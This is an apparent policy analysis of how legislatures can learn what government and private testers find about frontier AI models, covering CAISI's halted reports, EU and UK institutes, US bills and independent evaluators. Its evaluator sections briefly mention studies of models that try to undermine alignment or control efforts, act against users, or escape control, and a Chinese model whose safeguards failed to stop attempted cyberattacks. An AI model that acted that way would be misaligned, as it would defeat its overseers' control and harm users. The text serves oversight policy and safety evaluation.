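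The order put the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency in charge and required them to consult the Commerce Department through NIST, but it did not mention CAISI. Daniel Remler, also of CNAS, called it "a mystery" that the government's most experienced AI testers were not among those in charge.

A week later the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who works for the president. CAISI could still test models and share its findings inside the government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's story.

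On 12 June, three days after that story, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, over a disputed capability. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody. The department withdrew the last of the restrictions on 30 June. CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before the order, but the public couldn't read its findings, and Transformer found little sign that they affected the decision.

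Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected to the halt on 26 June. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's new role but asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued on commercial as much as democratic grounds, saying that CAISI's public reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models and helped private researchers improve their own tests.

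Fall resigned on 20 July after three months. A Commerce Department official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment had always been temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent head within weeks but had not done so by 8 November.

In October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to trouble coordinating with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's officials to report to it informally. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI. All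 these accounts rely on anonymous sources, though they agree on the main point.

### What CAISSI still publishes

NIST's list of CAISI's publications includes several from after the halt, among them advice on handling accidents during AI training and a draft guide to measuring uplift, so the Associated Press overstated the change when it wrote that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. The list also includes assessments of Kimi K3 and two other Chinese models, but no new assessment of an American developer's model.

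American models appear in these reports for comparison. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged that model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier, and about as good at cyberattacks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6. A senator who wants the government's public view of how well American models can break into a company network has to get it from the Kimi assessment, which uses them as the standard of comparison.

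The public may have lost less from the halt than the critics suggest. In the year before the halt, the assessments of named models on NIST's list were also of Chinese models, so officials seem to have prevented future reports on American models more than they interrupted a regular series. But the reports on Chinese models have also become narrower. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, complained in August that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in those models. Under the administration's own AI plan, CAISI was supposed to study both and publish "as appropriate".

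### The case for secrecy

According to the Wall Street Journal, the administration was concerned that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. An attacker could learn from a detailed report which model to use for which part of the job. Even a critic, Hickok (2026), accepts in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the classified threshold also serves to keep adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect.

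These are good reasons for hiding test questions and attack methods, but weaker ones for hiding results. Sanders points out that evaluators often keep their questions secret and still publish their scores and methods, including for cyber risks. CAISI did much the same with Kimi. A few days before the model was due to be available for download, CAISI reported that Kimi's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks, and that it could break into small, badly defended networks on its own. If such a report helps attackers, it helps them most with a model that no company can monitor or withdraw. The administration could reply that the American models are stronger and that China would like to know exactly how much stronger. That is a fair reason to withhold precise scores, but it doesn't explain why CAISI couldn't publish a general finding, such as whether a model passed a stated threshold.

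Hickok mainly objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to GAO, Congress's audit agency. Smaller companies and outside researchers can't find out where the NSA has set the threshold or whether the agency applies it consistently. She is right about the order, but GAO doesn't need the president to give it a role, because it already has a legal right to federal agencies' records.

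People also disagree about the move toward the White House. Some told the Associated Press that it could bring CAISSI more influence and money. Transformer's account of the Anthropic affair gives that view some support, because the people who mattered in that decision were those close to the president. Critics fear that the White House will soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Both could happen, with CAISSI having more say in decisions but telling Congress and the public less about the evidence for them.

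### What Congress can still see

Members of Congress wrote at least four letters about these events in the summer of 2026, including Budd's and Khanna's. Four House members, two from each party, wrote about the restrictions on Anthropic in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (U.S. House, 2026). Five Democratic senators asked about the whole system of review in another letter (U.S. Senate, 2026).

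| Date | From | What they asked for | Reply wanted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June | Four House members | The technical evaluations behind the restrictions on Anthropic, and who had taken part in them | 26 June |
| 26 June | Budd | Permission for CAISI to publish | No date |
| 3 August | Five senators | The standards for restricting a model, the officials responsible, and any role for outside experts | 30 days after receipt |
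| 13 August | Khanna | Why two directors had left, the agreements had gone from the website and officials had blocked reports | 1 September |

Two months after the president signed an order on the subject, the senators were asking which agencies and officials judged the risk from a model. None of the letters obliged anyone to answer. A committee can issue a subpoena, but normally only with the support of its majority, and six of the eleven signatories were in the minority in their chamber and had no Republican co-signer.

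The House members said they would welcome a briefing, in a classified setting if necessary, and the senators were willing to accept a classified annex. A classified briefing would be useful because members could hear the NSA's reasons and question its experts. But the agency would choose what to present, aides without clearances could not attend, and members could not repeat the evidence in a debate or ask an outside scientist whether it was sound. Senators had the same problem in 2003 when they questioned the Energy Department about its polygraph programme, and the deputy secretary would say only in a closed session what share of employees had failed. Members should therefore ask for the test reports themselves as well as a briefing.

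A committee could also ask GAO to review CAISI's records. That would take months, and the NSA's part of the work would be harder to examine because intelligence agencies have often resisted GAO. But GAO could establish simple facts requested in the letters, such as which American models CAISI had tested, what it concluded, and whether anyone outside it had changed the reports.

### Britain: more publication, no more power

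The British institute, UK AISI, also began in 2023 and publishes scores for named models. In July 2026 it reported how two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed on short single-skill tasks at four levels of difficulty and on long attacks on simulated networks.

The British institute's findings on American models often reach the public through the developers. Transformer notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several weaknesses that the institute found, but none that CAISI found. Legislators in any country can use these published findings, but the developers decide which ones to include.

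Britain's institute is at least as close to its government as CAISI now is to the White House. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA. Reporting to the centre of government therefore need not stop an institute from publishing. But British ministers have so far wanted the institute to publish, and another government could presumably give the same instruction that CAISI received.

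Parliament questions the institute mainly through the minister responsible for it. The House of Commons committee that covers science and technology can take evidence from ministers and officials, but civil servants speak on their minister's behalf, so a tester is unlikely to contradict the government in public. The committee can still press specific points, as it did in May 2024, when it took up reports that some developers had not let the institute test unreleased models and called on the next government to name any that had refused.

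### The European Union: a right to demand access

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the legal powers that the American and British institutes lack. Under the EU's AI Act, it can require the developer of a general-purpose model to supply documents. If these are not enough to show whether the developer is obeying the law, or if the office is investigating a serious EU-wide risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, and can demand the source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

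A scientific panel of independent experts, chosen by the Commission, can start this process. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, it can send the office a "qualified alert" with its reasons. The Commission then informs a board of national representatives and decides whether to investigate. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer on its behalf.

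These enforcement powers took effect only on 2 August 2026, so their practical value is still uncertain, though the possibility of a fine may already make developers more cooperative. The arrangement does not directly serve the European Parliament. Alerts go to the AI Office, which tests models to decide whether a company has broken the law. A member of the Parliament who wants to know whether a model can help build a weapon has no right to order a test and has to ask the Commission.

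### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). It would give the United States a similar right to demand access, and a programme meant from the start to inform Congress. The Act's stated purpose is to provide Congress with "the empirical data, lessons, and insights" it needs to oversee AI.

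The Energy Department would run the programme, starting within 90 days of the bill becoming law. The department already runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it has experience with secret technical work. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to take part. On request, it would have to hand over its code, its training data and the model's weights, which are the numbers produced by training and needed to run a copy. A developer that refused could not release the model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. The ban would probably worry a developer more than the minimum fine, which comes to $365 million a year, less than 0.2% of what Google's parent company planned to spend on AI in 2026.

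The computing threshold is easy to check but could miss a dangerous model that a developer had trained more efficiently. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it.

The bill does less to get the findings to Congress. Testing would be classified. The developer would receive a formal report on its model, but the bill gives Congress no right to it. Within 360 days, Congress would receive a plan for permanent regulation summarising and analysing the test results, with updates at least once a year. A model tested just after an update might not appear in a report to Congress for almost a year, and its developer could have replaced it several times by then. The bill does not require a public version, protect the programme's director or set a deadline for each assessment. The programme would end after seven years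 unless Congress renewed it.

The programme's mandate is also very broad. It would collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include an AI system escaping control, an enemy using it as a weapon, and serious damage to civil liberties or the labour market. Testers can find out whether a model can help someone build a weapon, but not what proportion of people want to build one.

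### Clauses that would protect the reports

On 25 June 2026, sixteen days after the news of the publication halt, the House Science Committee voted 29–0 to approve a more modest bill that would give CAISI a basis in law. As Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would have the centre test American and foreign models under voluntary agreements and let it hire up to 15 experts outside the normal civil service pay rules.

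A statute of this kind would make the centre harder to abolish quietly, but this bill would not have prevented the halt. Under a clause headed "Optional publication", the director may publish an evaluation if he thinks it appropriate. The commerce secretary appoints the director for no fixed term, and could replace one who published too many evaluations. The director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the president's science office, but the bill gives him no such right to send them to Congress. Two congressional committees would get a yearly report from the secretary on the centre's budget and goals, and on important new AI capabilities.

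The bill would also forbid the centre to publish any information from a developer without the developer's consent. That makes sense for trade secrets, but a developer might argue that a test score also needs its consent because the score is derived from the model it supplied. Congress could prevent this dispute by specifying that the results of the centre's own tests belong to the government.

A legal mandate also does not guarantee funding. The bill would authorise $20 million a year, which Obernolte himself called "insufficient", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it. Transformer's sources blamed a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee.

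A fixed term for the director would help a little by making an early departure conspicuous. One director lasted four days and another lasted three months. But the director of the FBI has a ten-year term, and Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017, less than four years into his. A fixed term protects a director only as far as the law limits the reasons for removal and the courts uphold those limits.

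A duty to publish is more useful, but an agency can ignore it, as the Pentagon recently did. The law requires the Pentagon's office for testing new weapons to post its annual reports online. According to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), the office moved the whole collection, including reports that had been public for years, behind a login that requires a Defense Department identity card. An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to piece together American weaknesses from the reports. The department had already cut the office's staff by about 74 per cent and its budget by nearly 80 per cent.

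The clause most likely to survive such treatment is one that sends each report directly to committees, because a committee that holds an unclassified report can publish it without asking the agency. The recipients should include the senior minority members, who may be the only ones with a reason to complain if a report fails to arrive. A deadline matters as much, since officials can otherwise delay a report without ever refusing to release it. Congress might write:

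> Within 30 days of finishing an evaluation of a frontier model, the director shall send a report to the chair and the senior minority member of each committee named in this section. The unclassified part of the report shall state the model and version tested, the test conditions, and the main results and their limits. If a classified annex is needed, it shall list everything left out of the unclassified part for security reasons and give the reason for each omission. No official outside the centre may change the findings. The centre shall publish the unclassified part 15 days after sending the report.

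Without the list of omissions, an agency could comply by publishing a nearly empty page, as NNSA did when it first released JASON's summary on plutonium. The 15 days would let a developer repair a weakness before attackers read about it. If a serious flaw takes longer to fix, the centre could withhold the details and still publish the overall result.

Presidents of both parties have objected to laws that stop them from reviewing what their subordinates tell Congress, and a president might refuse to obey this one. Even then, the committees would know that a report was overdue and who was holding it, which they did not know about CAISI's reports on American models in 2026.

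While testing is voluntary, a company that expects an embarrassing report can withhold its next model, leaving the centre with nothing to publish. Obernolte's bill keeps testing voluntary. Hawley and Blumenthal would make it compulsory but leave the results classified. To rely on the reports, Congress would need to require both access and publication. If it could pass only the duty to publish, it should have the centre name the developers that refused a test, so that members could at least question them.

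## Private evaluators: who chooses, pays and publishes

A legislature that can't get reports from a government institute can turn to private assessors. A few organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, test frontier models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and they employ the kind of people CAISSI and GAO struggle to hire. Some also have more money. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, while CAISSI had about $15 million for the whole year.

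Private assessors have also seen evidence that legislators haven't. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR's staff read the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the speedup might plausibly have passed two already. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been a more informative description. The public statement was defensible, but a legislator who read it would not have guessed how close to two the company's own estimate was.

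An assessor's independence is at risk when the company it judges is also its client. Even an assessor that takes no money from the developer needs its permission to do another assessment the next year.

Financial auditors have had this problem for much longer. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million to check its accounts and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron went bankrupt the next year. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. Listed companies still pay their auditors, but independent directors rather than managers now choose them, and auditors can't sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. A levy on listed companies funds a board that inspects the auditors' work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, concludes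 that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than company accounts do. AI assessors have no inspection board, and each developer sets its own rules on conflicts of interest.

### Inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work on those terms. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors.

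Transluce, a nonprofit research group, published the terms of its pilot with OpenAI in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares them with those of the study METR had just finished on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the payment terms for METR's study.

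| | METR's study at Anthropic, August–October 2026 | Transluce's six-week pilot at OpenAI, from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Anthropic decided whom to let in | OpenAI, which also approves each member of staff |
| Who pays | METR, apart from free use of Anthropic's models | Transluce, apart from computing, equipment and desks |
| Who controls access | Anthropic, which could decline requests | OpenAI, which decides on requests for more |
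| What the developer can remove | Any information not already public | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the assessor can always publish | Its broadest conclusions about risk, and whether they depended on redacted evidence | Whether OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions |

Both studies pass the payment test and fail the tests of choice and access.

Publication terms improved during 2026. Developers approved which non-public information METR could disclose in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's lawyers and press office had to approve the text, and OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information. METR reported that it had not changed its conclusions or tone, but warned readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal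 oversight. By November, Anthropic could remove evidence from METR's study, but not the main conclusions.

The evidence may be the part that matters to a legislature. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's study. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied a week later that the missing material was commercially sensitive and that the committee could have neither the full report nor the omitted information (White, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

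METR's staff had seen the material under a duty of confidence, so the details could be shared without giving them to competitors. White did not offer Byrne's committee a similar arrangement, such as a private reading by one technical adviser, which left the committee with only the information available to the public. According to Brinsa, METR itself thought that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

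OpenAI has two further ways to limit what the public learns. First, it can ask assessors to delay publication. This may be reasonable while engineers fix a security flaw, but if the delay lasts two months, the report could come out after the vote it was meant to inform. Second, Transluce is not allowed to publish any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those may include OpenAI's most capable models, and they matter most to a legislator who wants to know whether AI is speeding up AI research. Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This committee resembles the audit committee that Sarbanes–Oxley relies on, but its members have no duty to inform a legislature.

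### What Apollo's dispute with OpenAI shows about access

Assessors want to work inside developers because tests on a finished model come late. In Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the group points out that a developer may use a model internally long before releasing it, and that the danger depends partly on how well the company watches it. A team that sees only the released version can't check either. (How much technical access a given test needs is a separate question.)

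In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says it expected six people to spend four months at OpenAI examining whether models try to undermine efforts to align or control them. They would look at training, tests and the models' use inside the company, and at whether anyone could detect a model reasoning about such attempts.

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI was limiting the assessment to "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), the limits could leave Apollo unable to tell whether the models would act against users or whether safeguards would catch them.

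An outsider can't settle who is right without knowing exactly what the two sides agreed. But the dispute reached the public early because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. A developer that grants this right reveals very few trade secrets, and the explanation keeps readers from mistaking a narrow test for a broad one. Without that right, Apollo might have finished in the spring with a short, reassuring report on one part of one model's training.

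Other researchers had already complained that the programme fell far short of Altman's promise (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce said that its own access was not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but agreed that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. He thought it might satisfy the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies had pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Legislators should not count on a pledge worded like that for access, since a company can satisfy it with a narrow pilot.

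### Ties that do not show up in the accounts

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and METR would have to withdraw for conflicts of interest if it followed the rules for accountants. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre where some of those employees also work.

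The last point matters most for a legislature. METR doesn't need Anthropic's money, but its reputation and its best research depend on access that Anthropic can withdraw, whereas a bank can't shut out its supervisor. On social ties, Gyges is probably right about the accountants' rules, but applying them strictly would exclude a good part of a very small field. METR's conduct is also some evidence of its independence, since its staff criticised the wording of Anthropic's public report while still working inside the company, or very soon afterwards.

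Anthropic has also engaged Accenture as an evaluator, which raises the more familiar problem of a commercial conflict of interest. The consulting firm announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude, Anthropic's model, to large companies. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to do without Anthropic's business, but that doesn't guarantee independence, since Arthur Andersen was also large enough to do without Enron's. The rules for financial auditors would probably forbid such a partnership.

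### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Only a law can stop a developer from dismissing its assessors. On 23 July 2026, three Republicans and three Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced a bill that would do so, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. The bill grew out of a broader plan called the Great American AI Act, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would administer the FRONTIER Act.

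The bill places developers in three tiers, and the duties add up from one tier to the next.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report with each new frontier model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years | Publish a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
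| Very large | Had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion | Retain a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) |

The annual audit in section 4(c) covers only whether the developer followed its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. This rule doesn't stop the developer from hiring a different auditor the next year after an unfavorable report.

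Under section 5, an IVO has the wider task of judging whether the framework and the developer's governance, monitoring and safeguards are good enough. It must report at least every six months, and within seven days if it finds that an earlier favourable judgment no longer holds. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

The access clause is far stronger than anything in the voluntary agreements. On request, the developer must give the IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems, for models used internally as well as those on sale. The developer may impose only narrowly tailored security rules, and it faces a penalty of up to $1 million a day for breaking the clause. The IVO's report must describe any material limit on its access. This resembles Apollo's right to explain its limits, but Apollo could speak at once, whereas an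 IVO might wait up to six months for its next report. In the meantime, the IVO could refer the matter to the attorney general.

The rules on money are weaker. The developer chooses which licensed IVO to use. The bill bans payment by results only in its clause on annual audits, and it leaves IVOs' funding and conflicts of interest to regulations that the Under Secretary would write within 180 days. Weak regulations could therefore let a developer pay its IVO in ways that it could not pay its auditor.

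The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This gives IVOs a good reason to report bad news. But another clause reduces the pressure on them to be careful, because nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Fear of lawsuits is part of what keeps financial auditors careful, and the bill would rely almost entirely on the official who grants the licences to keep IVOs careful. Supporters could argue that no firm would accept the work if one missed danger might bankrupt it.

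The bill also requires the IVO to judge whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is partly a judgment about values, like the polygraph committee's choice between missed spies and false accusations. Congress should make it itself rather than leave it to a firm paid by the developer. Such a firm could decide in the developer's favour even if all its test results were correct.

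If the bill became law in January 2027, the licensing regulations would be due in July. If the first IVO got its licence that October, developers would have until October 2028 to retain one, and the first regular report might not arrive until April 2029.

### What would reach Congress

Each IVO report would go to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same moment, so the developer could not edit what the government saw. Congress is not on the list. The bill promises it three things:

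- From January 2028, a yearly report on serious safety incidents, with the information aggregated and the names removed (section 4(l)).
- A yearly report from GAO on the market for IVOs, including how independent they are from the industry (section 7).
- A copy of any emergency order restricting a model within three days, with the reasons and any technical assessment, and a summary of such orders twice a year (section 8(i)).

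Only the emergency orders would give a committee information about a named model. If an IVO found that a developer's protections against biological weapons were poor but the danger was not imminent, committee members would learn about it from the developer's website. The developer would have 30 days to post a summary of the findings and a copy of the report, which it could redact only for listed reasons such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. It would have to explain any redactions.

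The US attorney general, or any state attorney general who has opted in, can ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction that looks too broad. The bill gives committee chairs no such right. State attorneys general can also opt in to receive the IVO reports, though another clause mentions only redacted copies. If they can receive full reports, the attorney general of Vermont could read one that the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee would have to request from the Commerce Department or subpoena with the committee's support. The bill exempts the reports from the Freedom of Information Act, but that exemption does not apply to Congress.

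Section 9 would bar states from imposing their own audit, risk disclosure and incident reporting requirements on developers. A state legislature that distrusted an IVO's findings could not pass a law requiring a second opinion.

### Models below the computing threshold

The whole system depends on a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which also appears in S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Legislators like such thresholds because a developer knows how much computing a model used before anyone has tested it. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used less, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of Anthropic's computing had typically been too high, so outsiders might not have known that these models were below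 the threshold.

If Anthropic had trained even one model above the threshold, it would be a frontier developer and could not escape the FRONTIER Act this way. But the bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models and limits release reports and emergency orders to them. An IVO could examine Anthropic every six months and have no duty to look at a model below the threshold, even if most of Anthropic's customers were using it. The bill counts later fine-tuning toward the threshold, which might bring in a few more models.

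The Under Secretary could not correct this. The bill requires the Under Secretary to consider efficiency improvements when setting the threshold, which would normally be a reason to lower it, but section 3(f) permits only increases. Congress could allow decreases too. More simply, it could cover every general-purpose model from any company that meets the spending and revenue tests and let the IVO decide which ones deserve attention, though this would create some unnecessary paperwork for harmless models.

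### Anthropic's alternative

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would not need a licence. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the commerce secretary could issue a temporary order first and face a court later. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. The company conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

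Without a licensing requirement, METR and Apollo could start at once instead of waiting for regulations and an application. Licensing also gives power to whoever grants the licences, and an administration that disliked an assessor's findings could find a reason to refuse it a licence. That worry is plausible, since the White House removed a CAISI director after four days in April. But without licences a developer could hire a firm with no experience or one that always approved, and nobody could disqualify that firm after a failure. Congress could let existing assessors work under provisional licences for the first two years, and require the Under Secretary to give written reasons for any refusal, which a court could review.

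### Letting someone else choose, pay or receive the report

The most direct remedy is for the government to assign the assessor. The best evidence for it comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories must hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists published the results of an experiment there. Some factories chose and paid their auditors as usual. Others were randomly assigned an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone else might repeat the measurements. Under the usual system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. The randomly assigned auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories they audited later polluted less.

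The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't prove that random assignment alone would work. Smoke is also easier to measure than the quality of a safety framework. The FRONTIER Act already allows something like the experiment's repeat measurements, since the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. Adding random assignment would keep both the developer and the Commerce Department from picking a friendly assessor. Gujarat, however, had plenty of auditors. If only five IVOs held licences and two had conflicts with OpenAI, the draw would be among three, and the one chosen might know nothing about OpenAI's systems. METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. An assignment should therefore last two or three years, so that the assessor has time to learn the company but can't count on staying.

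The second remedy keeps private assessors but stops developers from paying them directly. Developers would instead pay a levy to a neutral body, which would pay the assessors. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a clearinghouse for this purpose. The levy could be small. To count as a very large developer under the FRONTIER Act, a company must spend at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. A levy of 0.1 per cent on six companies at that minimum would raise $20 million a year, as much as Obernolte's other bill would authorise for CAISSI. The actual amount would be much higher because several companies spend far more than the minimum.

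A levy has its own risks. The companies that fund the clearinghouse would ask for seats on its board, and if Congress had to approve its budget each year, they could lobby Congress instead. The levy would do little for assessors like METR and Transluce, which already refuse developers' money. It would mainly help create more such assessors, since few organisations can raise $71 million from donors.

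Neither change would tell Congress anything. For that, the assessor has to report to committees directly, which in the FRONTIER Act would take only a short amendment:

> An IVO shall submit each assessment report simultaneously to the Under Secretary, the developer, and the chair and senior minority member of each committee named in section 8. Those members, and staff whom they jointly approve, may read the full report in a secure room. Either member may ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction in the public version.

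Developers would reasonably object that Congress leaks. The Constitution protects members from lawsuits over anything they reveal in debate, so a company whose trade secret came out on the Senate floor could not recover damages. Its engineers might then tell the IVO only what the law required. The secure room reduces the risk of leaks. The IVO could also put secrets that its findings don't depend on, such as details of training methods, in an annex that stays with the Under Secretary. It would have to list the annex's contents in the report so that members could see what was missing and ask for it. Members would also need a technical adviser in the room to help them understand a report written for engineers.

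## Getting access and testing the claim

Private assessors report on the question they agreed on with the developer. If a committee has a different question, it needs someone to test the model, and outsiders can do that properly only if the developer agrees to give them access or the law requires it to.

### Agreement, subpoena or law

Voluntary agreements are the quickest route. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) tested it for ten business days through Anthropic's programming interface, which lets outsiders send requests to a model running on the company's computers. METR took no payment, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved it. A committee chair on good terms with a developer might get her own assessor the same two weeks by asking. But if the developer refused, or offered access only after the vote, she could do little.

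A committee can answer a refusal with a subpoena, an order to hand over documents or testify. In October 2015 a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed the chief executive of Backpage, a classified advertising website, for records of how it screened advertisements that might involve sex trafficking. He refused, and in March 2016 the Senate voted 96–0 to take him to court. In August a judge ordered him to comply. Even with that support in the Senate, the subcommittee didn't publish its report until January 2017, fifteen months after the subpoena.

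A subpoena can compel people to hand over existing records and testify about them. It works best for a document that legislators can name, such as METR's unredacted report on Anthropic. It probably couldn't make a developer prepare a version of its model without safeguards or run a new experiment.

Committees of the British House of Commons can also demand papers, but they have little means of punishing anyone who refuses, especially abroad. In November 2018 one committee ordered the founder of a small software company, who was visiting London, to hand over internal Facebook documents he had obtained in a lawsuit, and he did. Anthropic has a head of UK and Ireland, so Liam Byrne's committee could send her an order for METR's full report, though her office may not hold a copy.

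The last route is a law that makes access a condition of selling the model, as the EU's AI Act does and the FRONTIER Act would. Many AI safety laws don't go that far. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, and sets fines of up to $1 million for breaking it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. Companies often defined the risk they would accept with words like "severe", which are so vague that it is hard to fine a company for breaking its commitment. Publishing a framework also doesn't give assessors a model to test.

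### What each kind of access can settle

Access to a model can mean anything from an ordinary customer's account to a copy of the weights. The table gives four common levels.

| What the assessor can use | Claims it can help settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The product on sale | Whether a customer can get dangerous help despite the safeguards | What the model could do if the safeguards failed |
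| A version without safeguards | Whether the model can do the task, given the tools and instructions the testers supplied | Whether customers can reach that ability, and what further training would add |
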